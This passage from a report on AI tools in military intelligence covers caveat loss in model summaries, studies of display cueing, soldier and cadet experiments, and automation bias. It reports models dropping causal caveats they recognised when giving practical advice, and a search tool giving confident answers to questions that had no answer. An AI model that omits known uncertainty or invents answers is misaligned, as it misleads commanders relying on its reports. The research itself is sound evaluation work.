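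No simple technical setting fixes all these faults. Peters and Chin-Yee found that making a model's output as predictable as possible cut the odds of a broad claim by 76%. But *From 'May' to 'Is'* found that always choosing the most likely next word, which is nearly the same setting, made models distort certainty more. An engineer who tested only for broad claims could therefore choose a setting that drops more caveats.

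Other evidence is mildly encouraging. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) counted hedges, meaning words that weaken a claim, in Japanese YouTube transcripts and their summaries. The summaries lost conversational hedges, but formal expressions of uncertainty, the kind intelligence reports use, became relatively more prominent. However, counting hedges does not show whether each one is still attached to the right claim, so a summary that moved "possibly" from a claim about guns to one about the weather would have the same count.

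The purpose of a request also affects how cautious models are about evidence. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, business data that showed a correlation but could not establish causation. Half of the 480 trials used an academic request, and the other half used a practical one, such as what a company should do. The models pointed out the limits of the evidence in 92% to 100% of the academic trials but only 7% to 18% of the practical ones. When Okumura asked them to reconsider the causal relationship, they restored the caution in 71% to 100% of cases.

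These are among the newest models in any of the tests, so progress since 2024 has not removed this fault. The models could evidently recognise the problem, but did not mention it when asked for advice. Okumura did not ask them to summarise, and his follow-up question strongly hinted at the answer. Still, "summarise this for the commander's decision" is a practical request, so it may get fewer caveats than "assess the strength of this evidence".

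*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. It also cites work showing that models tend to give decisive answers with few hedges. An officer asking about an imminent attack would be describing a severe scenario and might well sound anxious, so a model could be less likely to explain the probabilities.

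### What "unlikely" means to a model

A summary can also keep the uncertainty but change its degree. Sherman Kent of the CIA studied this problem among human analysts and tried to establish what probabilities readers attach to words such as "probable". *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a survey of 123 people on 17 such expressions and found significant differences for 12. The model's and the respondents' typical values for "likely" were 15 percentage points apart, while those for "almost certain" were the same.

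Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, repeated the comparison with 19 models, 11 expressions and a benchmark from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the right order. They gave "possible" an average of about 51%, compared with 37% for people, and most also gave "unlikely" a higher probability than people do. So a commander who reads "unlikely" in a model's own assessment may think the danger is less likely than the model estimated.

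Petridis and colleagues also tested consistency. They gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and later asked the model to turn that word back into a number. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average. Llama 3 8B was off by 27.7, which is worse than answering "50" every time.

Large recent models did well on this test, but size seems to matter more than age. GPT-5.4 nano, a small version of a recent model, was off by 26.8 points, whereas the older but larger GPT-4o was off by 7.1. This could matter at sea or near the front, where a unit with a poor data link may have to run a small model on its own computers. Results from the best models would then be a poor guide to how the unit's own tool performs.

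These tests present words without any context. Petridis and colleagues cite Belem and others, who found that models assign a higher probability to the same expression when it describes something they already rate as true. People do this too, but much less. A model might therefore discount "an attack is likely" if nothing in its training makes that attack seem plausible. This would be similar to the American planners' mistake in 1941.

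A summariser that copies "unlikely" from the original avoids most of these problems. They arise when it paraphrases the word, turns a number into words or merges several judgements into one.

### One invented report and three summaries

The following report and its summaries are invented.

> At 02:10 a drone filmed four vehicles, possibly towed guns, moving south on the valley road. Cloud hid most of the road. A new source with no track record says the brigade is preparing to attack. The brigade usually holds exercises here at this time of year. We assess with low confidence that an attack within 72 hours is unlikely.

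| Invented summary | What it leaves out | Apparent urgency |
|---|---|---|
| A. Enemy guns are moving south on the valley road, and a source says the brigade is preparing to attack. | "Possibly", the cloud, the source's lack of a record, the usual exercises and the analyst's judgement | Much too high |
| B. An attack within 72 hours is unlikely. | The low confidence and all the evidence | Too low |
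| C. Attack within 72 hours unlikely, but low confidence because cloud hid most of the road. Four vehicles, possibly guns, moved south. An untried source reports attack preparations, though exercises are usual now. | The time of the sighting and the name of the road | About right |

Summary A might lead the commander to move the reserve. Everything in it comes from the report, so it could easily pass a check for invented facts. Its main fault is that it gives the alarming evidence without the analyst's reasons for discounting it.

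Summary B makes the threat look less urgent because it leaves out the low confidence, so "unlikely" sounds like a settled judgement. With the low confidence restored, the sensible response is to send another drone when the cloud clears, which takes far fewer resources than moving a brigade. Dropping a caveat can therefore make a threat look more or less urgent, depending on which caveat is missing.

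*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) lists questions for judging summaries, which would catch some of this. One is whether the summary overstates a conclusion by omitting hedges, and another is whether it keeps the original wording and size of any likelihood. Summary A fails both. Summary B passes the second because it keeps "unlikely", so a test for intelligence summaries should check likelihood and confidence separately.

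Summary C is nearly twice as long as A, so a headquarters that limits every item to one line will push its software, or its captains, towards writing summaries like A or B.

### Tests on intelligence reports

Few studies use anything like an intelligence report. The closest material comes from cyber security, where analysts write about hackers' identities, methods and targets. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on this kind of work, found that many papers treat drafting a report as equivalent to producing verified intelligence. Verified intelligence needs traceable claims, calibrated confidence, visible disagreements between sources and an analyst's review. No paper in the survey showed a language model fully meeting that standard. In one evaluation it covers, models could draft structured material early in an investigation,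 but none wrote acceptable reports on the hardest questions, such as who was behind a complex attack.

*From Sandbox to Enforcement* (2026) describes a more promising design. Its software labels each piece of evidence by how well other sources support it before passing it to a language model. In a worked example, the model wrote a report of 16 statements. Fifteen cited supporting evidence, and none cited evidence that did not exist. This is a single example, and a statement can cite evidence correctly without keeping its label. For instance, it could present an uncorroborated sighting as certain.

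None of these studies scored summaries against ICD 203, the directive that sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, and public tests of that kind appear to be scarce. An armed force could run one on its own archive by having the software write commanders' summaries of old reports with known caveats, then counting how many likelihoods, confidence levels and source warnings the summaries keep. It would need to repeat the test after every software update, since the results from civilian texts show that a new model can be worse than the one it replaces.

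## Laboratory experiments on displays that highlight some threats and dim others

Tests of language models show what ends up in a summary or near the top of a list, but not where people look afterwards. For decades, psychologists have studied where people look by having them search a scene while a display marks some places or objects as important, usually with an arrow or a box. They call this cueing.

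In most of these experiments, the researchers decided beforehand what the display would highlight and when it would be wrong, so the display followed a script rather than using AI. The military experiments described here date from 1998 to 2005. Recent work with augmented-reality headsets, which lay computer graphics over the wearer's view, shows which of the earlier results still hold.

### What a cue saves and what it skips

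Someone looking for one object among many similar ones will, in the simplest theory, check them one at a time and stop on finding it. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, give the average time this takes as

a + nT ÷ 2

where n is the number of objects, T is the time needed to inspect each one, and a is the time needed to confirm the find and respond. The formula divides by two because the target turns up, on average, about halfway through. A perfect cue cuts the time to a + T, since the searcher inspects only one object. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, people looking for one of 32 objects around a room took about 10 seconds alone and 5 with the best cue. Those figures fit an inspection time of about a third of a second per object, plus 4.7 seconds to confirm and respond.

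By the same formula, a searcher without a cue inspects about half the objects, and so would come across any other important object by chance in roughly half of all searches. With a perfect cue, the searcher inspects only one object in 32. An officer who goes straight to the flagged report will likewise miss matters nobody asked about that they would have come across by reading the queue in order of arrival.

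In real scenes, however, bright or oddly shaped objects catch the eye wherever the arrow points. The theory also does not predict whether people will search more widely if they are warned to.

### The nuclear device beside the tank

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested this at the University of Illinois for the US Army Research Laboratory, in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*. Their 16 participants were eight civilian students or staff and eight Army personnel, six of whom worked with the university's officer-training programme. Each participant played a scout, sitting in a room-sized virtual-reality chamber with hilly terrain on the walls and wearing glasses that imitated a helmet-mounted display.

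In each trial the participant had to find a camouflaged tank, soldier or land mine and report its direction. An arrow on the display always pointed to tanks, never to soldiers, and to half of the mines. The arrow was never wrong. One trial in ten also contained a nuclear device, within 15 degrees of either a tank or a soldier. The display never pointed to the device, but the researchers had told participants that reporting it took priority over the other targets. They also made it stand out more from the background than the other targets, and tried to place it where the participant's view would pass over it during the search.

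Participants found the tanks and soldiers about 98% of the time. They found the nuclear device in 72% of trials when it was near a soldier, but in only 53% when it was near a tank that the display was pointing to.

Participants found the mines that the display pointed to with an arrow much faster than the others, though not significantly more often. They tended to turn to the right first, as if reading a line of text, and so took longer to find things on the left-hand wall. When an arrow pointed to a mine, this delay disappeared.

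Yeh and colleagues concluded that cueing guided participants' search more strongly than target priority did. Participants knew which target mattered most, but the arrow still drew them away from it. This is the finding most relevant to a headquarters, where the intelligence section likewise knows its commander's priority intelligence requirements. Military experience did not seem to help. The Army personnel remembered the positions of objects better than the civilians did, but the two groups showed the same pattern on nearly every other measure. With eight people in each group, only a large difference would have been detectable.

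Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from the 19-point gap. The arrow always pointed to tanks and never to soldiers, so part of the gap may have arisen because tanks were easier to notice. The display pointed to only half of the mines, which would have allowed a cleaner comparison, but the device never appeared beside a mine.

Each trial also ended once the participant had reported one object, so somebody who reported the tank could not go on to find the device. This is similar to a watch officer dealing with the top alert and moving on to the next task. A staff that keeps working through the same reports all night would probably miss less.

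The technical report appears to describe the first experiment in a 1999 *Human Factors* article by the same three researchers. If so, a review that treats the two as separate findings counts that experiment twice.

### Where to put the highlight

Yeh and colleagues also compared two ways of drawing the cue. Half of the participants saw a marker that stayed directly over the tank as they turned their heads. The other half saw a marker in a fixed place on the display, which showed only that the tank was somewhere in view.

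Participants found the nuclear device more often when the symbols were attached to the scene, probably because these symbols drew attention to the terrain rather than to the display. The difference was statistically clear only when the device was near a soldier.

But participants who had the attached symbols were less accurate at telling friendly tanks and soldiers from enemy ones, which they had to judge by the direction the target was facing. Yeh and colleagues could not fully explain this, though they had warned that a marker might cover details a scout needs. A box around a vehicle in a drone image could likewise make the vehicle easier to notice but harder to identify.

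### Less reliable cues leave people more alert

The arrow in that experiment was always right, and real software is not. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, ran a similar search with 16 military personnel. Half of them steered through the terrain while the others watched. The cues were correct either every time or 75% of the time. (This seems to be the study behind a better-known article of 2001, although Warden and colleagues give the reliability of the cues in that article as 85%.)

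The cues again helped people find the expected targets and drew attention away from the unexpected ones. But participants found more of the unexpected targets near a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable, apparently because people who knew the display could be wrong kept looking around. Making the terrain more detailed or letting participants steer did not directly change how much they trusted the display.

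A headquarters would like its filter to be accurate and its users to stay alert, but the result means that these aims may conflict. The better a program is at flagging the kinds of threat it can recognise, the less its users may look for other kinds.

How specific a cue should be can also depend on how reliable it is. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, cites earlier work in which a precise cue worked best when it was reliable, but a cue covering a larger area worked better when it was unreliable. When a sighting is doubtful, a display may therefore help an analyst more by suggesting another look at a whole road than by drawing a box around one vehicle.

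### Dimming the less threatening aircraft

A display can also direct attention by dimming less important items. St John, Smallman and colleagues tested this in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (2005) with 27 experienced US Navy users in a realistic air defence simulation. The users watched a crowded airspace and took defensive action against serious threats. An algorithm continually reassessed the threat from each aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. It was a working program rather than a script, though it used rules of thumb and long predates current AI.

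With dimming, users' responses to threatening aircraft were 25% timelier than with an ordinary display. The gain was largest for threats towards the edges of the screen. Users spot-checked the algorithm's assessments rather than simply accepting them, and the dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats. Of the 27 users, 25 preferred the display with dimming.

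This is the most favourable result for filtering in any of these experiments, and its participants most resembled the people who would use such a display at sea. Several differences from the search for the nuclear device could explain the better outcome. A dimmed aircraft stays on the screen, so the user can look at it again later. The users were also monitoring a changing situation, so the task did not end when they found a particular target. They also distrusted the algorithm from the start, which St John and colleagues considered appropriate. A crew that had used it for a year without seeing a mistake might check less often.

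The earlier example of 1,000 overnight reports shows the difference between dimming an item and removing it. An officer who saw only the flagged reports caught 8.55 of the 10 urgent ones on average. Suppose instead that the program only highlights its choices and the officer has time to read the whole queue. Suppose also that the highlighting draws attention away from the other reports, so that the officer's chance of recognising the one urgent report the program missed falls from 95% to about 70%, the same proportional drop as in the nuclear-device experiment. The officer then catches 9.25 on average, compared with 9.5 without highlighting.

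On these assumptions, highlighting some reports does a little harm and hiding the others does more. But the officer often doesn't have time to read the whole queue, and then the unflagged reports go unread whether they are hidden or dimmed.

### Following an arrow to the wrong object

Warden and colleagues studied what happens when the cue is wrong. Fifty-six psychology students wore augmented-reality headsets and searched a room for one object among 48. The objects were small constructions of coloured toy blocks, many of them very alike. Each student saw a picture of the target for five seconds before starting to search. In some trials an arrow pointed to the object; in others, a small map showed its location, or the picture stayed on the display.

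For half of the students, the cue was wrong in 17% of trials, and the researchers had warned them that it might be. When the cue was wrong, the target was missing from the room, and the arrow pointed to a near match that differed in details such as a block's colour or shape. To answer correctly, the student had to notice the difference and report that the target was absent.

The table gives the students' accuracy with the arrow and with the picture. The last column is a weighted average of the two before it.

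| Help given | Accuracy when the cue was right | Accuracy when the cue was wrong | Average with 17% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow to the object | 89% | 13% | about 76% |
| Picture of the target | 80% | 43% | about 74% |
| None | – | – | about 65% |

The map produced almost the same pattern as the arrow. The arrow was the fastest aid, saving about 10 seconds over an unaided search, while the picture slowed people down.

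So students with a fallible arrow did better overall than students with no help, even though they did very badly when the arrow was wrong. Those trials were harder anyway because the target was absent, but the response times suggest that most students never made the comparison. Students who correctly rejected a wrong arrow took about 41 seconds on average. Those who accepted it took 11, not much longer than students took when the arrow was right.

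If people kept behaving this way, the arrow would become worse than the picture once it was wrong about 23% of the time, and no better than no help at about 32%. People would probably trust a less accurate arrow less, so these percentages are a rough guide. They also depend on counting all errors equally. If picking the wrong object means firing on a civilian vehicle, the picture could be the better choice even when the arrow is wrong only 17% of the time.

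Warden and colleagues attribute the difference between the two aids to the task each left to the students. A student who followed the arrow had to compare the object with a fading memory of the target. With the picture still on the display, the student could compare the two directly, and had to, because the display did not mark which object was the target. In an intelligence section, the nearest equivalent to the picture is a flag that opens the original report or image next to the program's label, so that checking the label does not require memory or a second search through the archive.

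The students also sometimes failed to follow correct cues. In the group whose cues were always right, average accuracy with the best cue was 92%, although following it every time would have given 100%.

### Whether the tunnelling recurs

Yeh and colleagues' main finding, that an arrow pointing to one threat makes people miss another, is now called attentional tunnelling. Warden and colleagues describe similar results from other research. In a meta-analysis of head-up displays, which project flight information onto a pilot's forward view, displays that matched the outside scene generally helped pilots but made them worse at detecting events the display did not show. In a military study, a more immersive three-dimensional display improved people's performance on whatever was in view but made them worse at noticing events out of view.

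Warden's own experiments are the closest recent test. In three of them, people searched for a routine target, which the display might point to, and a rarer, higher-priority target, which it never pointed to. The first experiment used a desktop screen, the second an augmented-reality headset and the third a virtual-reality environment.

In every experiment, people missed the high-priority target slightly more often when the display pointed to the routine one. But the differences were too small to rule out chance, even after Warden pooled the results from about 120 people. The pooled effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 percentage point fewer errors to 10 points more, well below the 19-point gap of 1998. Warden notes that each person saw the rare target only a few times, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest effect.

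The harm from wrong cues, by contrast, was large and appeared every time, but it was not clearly worse for the most helpful displays. Some researchers would have expected it to be, based on what they call the lumberjack principle, which holds that the more automation helps when it is right, the more it hurts when it is wrong, as a taller tree falls harder. Warden found that two cues together, such as an arrow and a map, worked better than one. When the cues were wrong, the pair caused only slightly more errors than a single cue in the pooled results.

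Occasional wrong cues reduced accuracy most with the headset, which shows its graphics only within a narrow window. Warden suggests that people who could see less of the scene at once relied on the cue instead of checking for themselves. Something similar might happen at a headquarters whose slow data link limits what its staff can see.

Current evidence that highlighting causes errors of commission is stronger than the evidence that it causes errors of omission. The 1998 result is still a good reason to test for errors of omission, but its figures of 53% against 72% can't be assumed to hold in an intelligence section.

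### False alarms and misses

According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007), designers typically set the flagging threshold low because they assume that misses do more harm than false alarms. They do not always realise that frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore the system's advice altogether. This cry-wolf effect can undo the benefit of the low threshold.

In the overnight queue, lowering the threshold so that the program flags 248 routine reports instead of 50 would raise the number of urgent reports the officer catches from 8.55 to about 9.4, if the officer still recognised 95% of the urgent reports shown. But if opening the extra routine reports brought that rate below about 86%, the officer would catch fewer than before. A headquarters can find out whether this has happened only by measuring how the officer and the program perform together.

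Warden and colleagues report that people trust automation less as it becomes less reliable, but respond more to false alarms than to misses. That is understandable, since misses often go undiscovered. A program whose errors are mostly misses can therefore keep its users' trust for longer than its reliability warrants.

Whether a missed target or a false alarm does more harm depends partly on what the user can still see. If the whole scene remains visible, a miss leaves the user roughly as well off as without the software, apart from any tunnelling, but a false alarm leaves the user worse off because accepting the wrong answer is quicker than checking it. This would fit the pattern in Warden's experiments. Misses may well do more harm than false alarms when the program hides the reports it passes over.

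### Is filtering safer than recommending?

Software that only gathers and orders information can still lead people to choose wrongly, though people often assume it is safer because a person makes the choice. The arrow in the toy-block experiment only pointed to an object, which belongs to the early stages of the four-stage model that Parasuraman and colleagues proposed. Students who knew that the arrow could be wrong still chose incorrectly in 87% of the trials in which it was.

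A reasonable objection to this comparison is that the student in the experiment only had to pick an object, so accepting the arrow's target was almost the same as making the decision. A commander who hears about guns on a road still has to decide whether to move a brigade, send another drone or wait, and colleagues with other information may disagree. An error in the early stages has more chances to be caught than a bad recommendation that reaches the commander just before the deadline.

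This gives more protection when the later steps bring in new information. If the colleagues are looking at the same highlighted map, their agreement adds little. Some flags are also almost recommendations. When a box on a targeting screen is labelled "enemy artillery", the operator has little more to do than the student had.

None of these cueing experiments compared an arrow with advice about what to do, so they cannot establish which is riskier. They do show that limiting software to the early stages is not enough to make it safe. Among the displays that only directed attention, results ranged from 13% accuracy when the arrow was wrong to largely unchanged threat judgements among Navy users. The displays that did better kept the evidence visible and left people with a reason to look at it themselves.

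However, the students who rejected a wrong arrow spent about 30 seconds longer than those who followed it. An extra 30 seconds on each of 59 flagged reports would add about half an hour to an officer's work every night.

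## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and intelligence students advised by AI

In the cueing experiments, people looked for one object while a display pointed to a location. Intelligence staff have a harder job, because they must read contradictory documents, write an assessment and decide how sure they are of it. Two recent experiments come closer to that work. One gave German soldiers a language model to help them analyse a gas attack, and the other gave American cadets an adviser, sometimes an AI, that told them whether an aircraft was hostile.

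### Fifty articles about a gas attack

On 4 April 2017, sarin gas killed at least 86 people in Khan Shaykhun, an opposition-held town in north-western Syria. The US, British, French and German governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas. Syria, Russia and Iran said Syrian aircraft had dropped ordinary bombs, which hit an insurgent gas store. The United States responded by firing cruise missiles at a Syrian airfield.

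Nitzl and colleagues based their experiment with the German tool deepCOM on these events. They collected 50 news articles, including some from French, Russian, Arabic and Persian outlets. About a third were directly useful, another third mentioned the attack only in passing (in stock-market news, for instance), and the rest were unrelated to it. All 50 contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so searching for both terms could not separate the useful articles from the others.

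The participants were 29 soldiers, aged 20 to 33, on a German master's course in intelligence. Fourteen were randomly assigned AI features: a search that answers questions, automatic summaries, and labels for people, places, organisations and times. The other 15 used the same screen with a keyword search, the opening words of each paragraph instead of a summary, and no labels.

Participants had 25 minutes to answer 21 questions from an imaginary commander, citing a source for each answer. They then had five minutes to rate how likely various statements were to be true and how confident they felt. Seven experienced military analysts had set the standard by doing the same task without the AI features or a time limit, taking 3 hours and 49 minutes on average.

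The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average and those without it scored 11.5. If the AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. But with so few people, the true average gain could plausibly be from about 2 to 12 points.

The table shows the scores for each block of questions, using figures from Nitzl and colleagues' preprint. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the AI made no difference.

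| Type of question | Block | With AI | Without AI | Gain | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short facts | 1 | 3.57 | 2.47 | 45% | 0.2% |
| Short facts | 3 | 3.57 | 2.13 | 67% | under 0.1% |
| Longer factual answers | 4 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 53% | 6% |
| Longer factual answers | 6, first part | 3.21 | 1.40 | 130% | 5% |
| Complex or disputed matters | 2 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 14% | 37% |
| Complex or disputed matters | 5 | 1.71 | 1.00 | 71% | 22% |
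| Complex or disputed matters | 6, second part | 1.50 | 0.87 | 73% | 38% |

Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the AI features help mainly with direct factual questions, such as who controlled the town, and help less as the information becomes more complex and ambiguous. This is plausible, and it would matter to a commander, whose most important questions rarely have a direct factual answer.

The figures support this only weakly. The soldiers with AI also scored higher on all three complex blocks, and in two of them the proportional gain was larger than for the short facts. Individual scores varied so much that chance could explain those gains, but this does not show that there was no gain. Two of the complex blocks also came late in the test, when both groups were running out of time. The experiment therefore shows that AI helped with short factual questions, but it remains uncertain whether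 it helped with complex ones.

It also cannot show which feature helped, since every soldier in the AI group had all three. They rated the summaries highest, at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the search and 3.1 for the labels. Three soldiers had planned to use the labels to find relevant articles but gave up, for reasons such as the software labelling people as places.

### Better answers without more confidence

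The soldiers with AI also came closer to the experts when rating how likely the statements were. Their ratings deviated by an average of 0.85 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.04 for the other soldiers, a difference that was barely statistically significant. For example, nearly all the experts and most of the soldiers with AI rated it "highly unlikely" that the gas had been something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two, while the other soldiers' average rating was "unlikely".

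The soldiers' confidence did not differ significantly between the groups. Nitzl and colleagues had expected soldiers who did better work to be more confident, and they suggest that time pressure left everyone feeling they had missed something. Another possible explanation is the wording of the question, which asked how confident the soldiers were, given the quality of the available information. Both groups had the same 50 articles, so similar answers may have been correct.

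This result is mildly reassuring about automation bias, because deepCOM did not make soldiers more confident without also making them more accurate, which would have been dangerous. Both groups were less confident than the experts, averaging 2.0 on a three-point scale against the experts' 2.4.

The users believed that the AI would speed up analysis, but the experiment did not measure speed, because all the soldiers, with or without AI, were given 30 minutes. In the preprint, Nitzl and colleagues inferred a "massive time saving" by comparing those 30 minutes with the nearly four hours the experts took. The published article makes the claim more cautiously, but the comparison is still poor, because the researchers set the soldiers' time and let the experts take as long as they wanted.

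The scoring could also have hidden some of the tool's strengths. The experts' answers defined what was correct, so a soldier who used the AI to find something all seven experts had missed could not earn credit for it. The test also used only 50 articles, which is few enough to manage with a keyword search. With several thousand, the advantage of AI might be much larger, but there might also be many more relevant articles that nobody opened.

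One of the four authors works for Aleph Alpha, the German company that, according to the preprint, developed deepCOM. The article nevertheless declares no commercial or financial relationship that could amount to a conflict of interest. Random assignment protects the comparison from some kinds of bias, but the researchers chose the scenario and wrote the questions and marking scheme. A larger replication by people with no stake in the product would add a lot to the evidence.

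### Questions that had no answer

The AI search wrongly answered both trick questions in the test. One asked which other nations had taken part in the US air strike, and the correct answer was none. The other asked for the signs of a conventional explosion without a release of poison gas, and a correct answer was that there were no such signs.

Nitzl and colleagues explain that the language model always finds some passage that could answer the question. In their discussion, they do not report how many soldiers passed the wrong answers on. A soldier with time to read the passages deepCOM cites could have caught the mistake. Newer models may be better at indicating when the sources contain no answer, but a headquarters would have to test this on its own tool.

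The second trick question matters most for urgency, because its wording assumes that signs exist. An intelligence officer who wants to know whether the enemy will attack within 72 hours might type, "What are the signs that the enemy is preparing to attack?" If the tool always finds something, it will find a sign in a large collection of reports every night. The officer may then mistake a normal night for an alarming one, even though every passage the tool cites is real. The officer could easily check for this by also asking for signs of a routine exercise. If the tool produces an equally convincing list, the first list is weak evidence of an attack.

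### Cadets identifying aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin studied how future officers react when an adviser may be wrong. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to take an online test, and 236 completed it. The cadets were all taking a compulsory international relations course, which offered them a bonus of 0.1% of the course points for taking part. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

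Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wingtips and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. They answered first, then saw an adviser's verdict and could keep or change their answer.

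The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst. Some participants read that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions, while others read that it was still being tested and trained. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right only about half the time, however the adviser was described. In some rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

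The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. The cadets changed a correct answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. The researchers counted both groups as rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials. They conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias, but no less prone to algorithm aversion.

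### What the percentages count

The paper gives several sets of figures for what seems to be the same behaviour. They are easier to interpret side by side.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials in which the advice was wrong (regression estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
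| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the text | 6.5% | 11.6% |

The first two rows differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9% is a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The regression uses only the trials in which the advice was wrong, and also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and trust in it. If half the advice was wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258 trials (7.8%) and the civilians in 143 of about 796 (18.0%), which is close to the regression's estimates. The higher figures are the better guide to how people behave when their software is wrong.

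The last two rows contradict each other, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain why. The rates in the text are about half those in the tables, possibly because one set includes trials that the other leaves out. The cadets' rates are well below the civilians' in both sets, so the direction of the difference seems reliable even though its size does not.

The 45% figure for rejecting correct advice has a more serious problem. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the researchers had included every easier round with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the person's first answer. Someone who was right at first, received matching advice and kept their answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

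As a rough calculation, suppose again that half the advice was right, and that first answers were as accurate as during practice, when the cadets got 77% right and the civilians 52%. The cadets would then have received right advice after about 59 wrong answers and rejected it about half the time, while the civilians would have rejected such advice about 80% of the time. First answers were probably less accurate under time pressure, so both figures could be far from the true rates. But the two groups may have differed considerably in algorithm aversion even though the published percentages are almost equal.

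### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and the cadets knew much more about it than the civilians. Thirty-three of the 236 cadets answered both of the survey's AI quiz questions correctly, compared with 25 of about 9,000 people in the original survey.

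The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than chance with only two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, especially one that has supposedly been tested extensively. The civilians could not have known that this adviser was also no better than chance, so following it was not clearly automation bias. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

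Motivation may also explain part of the gap. The cadets expected to become officers, and their course director had asked them to take part. The civilians were members of the public answering a survey, and some may have clicked through it without much thought.

The surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little, and the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training. The first reason is convincing for the pictures. The second is doubtful here, since university-educated people under 25 are among those most likely to have taken up chatbots after 2022. Kahn and colleagues accept that the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes partly from tools that appeared in those years. A civilian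 student in 2025 might therefore have behaved more like a cadet than like a civilian student in 2022.

The groups also differed in nationality and sex. The cadets all attended an American academy and 72% were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men. Testing cadets and students at ordinary American universities in the same month would remove most of these doubts.

### What the cadets said about AI

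After the test, participants said whether they agreed with seven statements about AI. The table shows net agreement (the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed) for four of them.

| Statement | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| AI is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |
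| AI is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |

The cadets were also more likely than the civilians to worry that AI is dangerous (36.2% against 16.2%). They were enthusiastic about the technology but doubted that it is more accurate than people.

According to the rates in the paper's text, cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when they read that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. The civilians hardly reacted to either description.

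It is encouraging that the cadets responded to evidence of testing, since doing so is part of calibrated reliance. But the adviser described as tested was right no more often than the other one, and the cadets had no way to discover this during the experiment. A label such as "validated" could likewise mislead careful officers in a headquarters.

In the regression, neither trust in AI nor knowledge of it had a detectable effect on whether someone followed wrong advice, but West Point cadets were less likely to follow it. The survey's questions about AI do not seem to have captured whatever protected the cadets.

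### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, Horowitz and Kahn. It tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between.

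The researchers combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The chance that people changed their answer after advice from an AI rose from roughly 20% at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25% in the middle, then fell to 16% at the top. For familiarity alone, such as having heard about AI in the news or from friends, the chance rose from roughly 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

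For armed forces, this suggests that a short briefing on AI could make matters worse by giving staff enough confidence to rely on a system but not enough understanding to doubt it. But the evidence for this is thin. Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not train anyone, so their study cannot show that a person would move along the curve while learning. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a 0-to-1 index, so there were few high scorers from whom to establish what happens at the top of the range. Background in AI also explained very little of the variation in who changed their answer.

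Half the advice was right, so the share of changed answers that went from wrong to right is a better measure than how often people changed their answers. Among people who had done badly in practice, this share was about half for those who knew little about AI, which is what blind switching would produce. It rose to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. People who knew more about AI therefore seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, which is more useful than following less of it.

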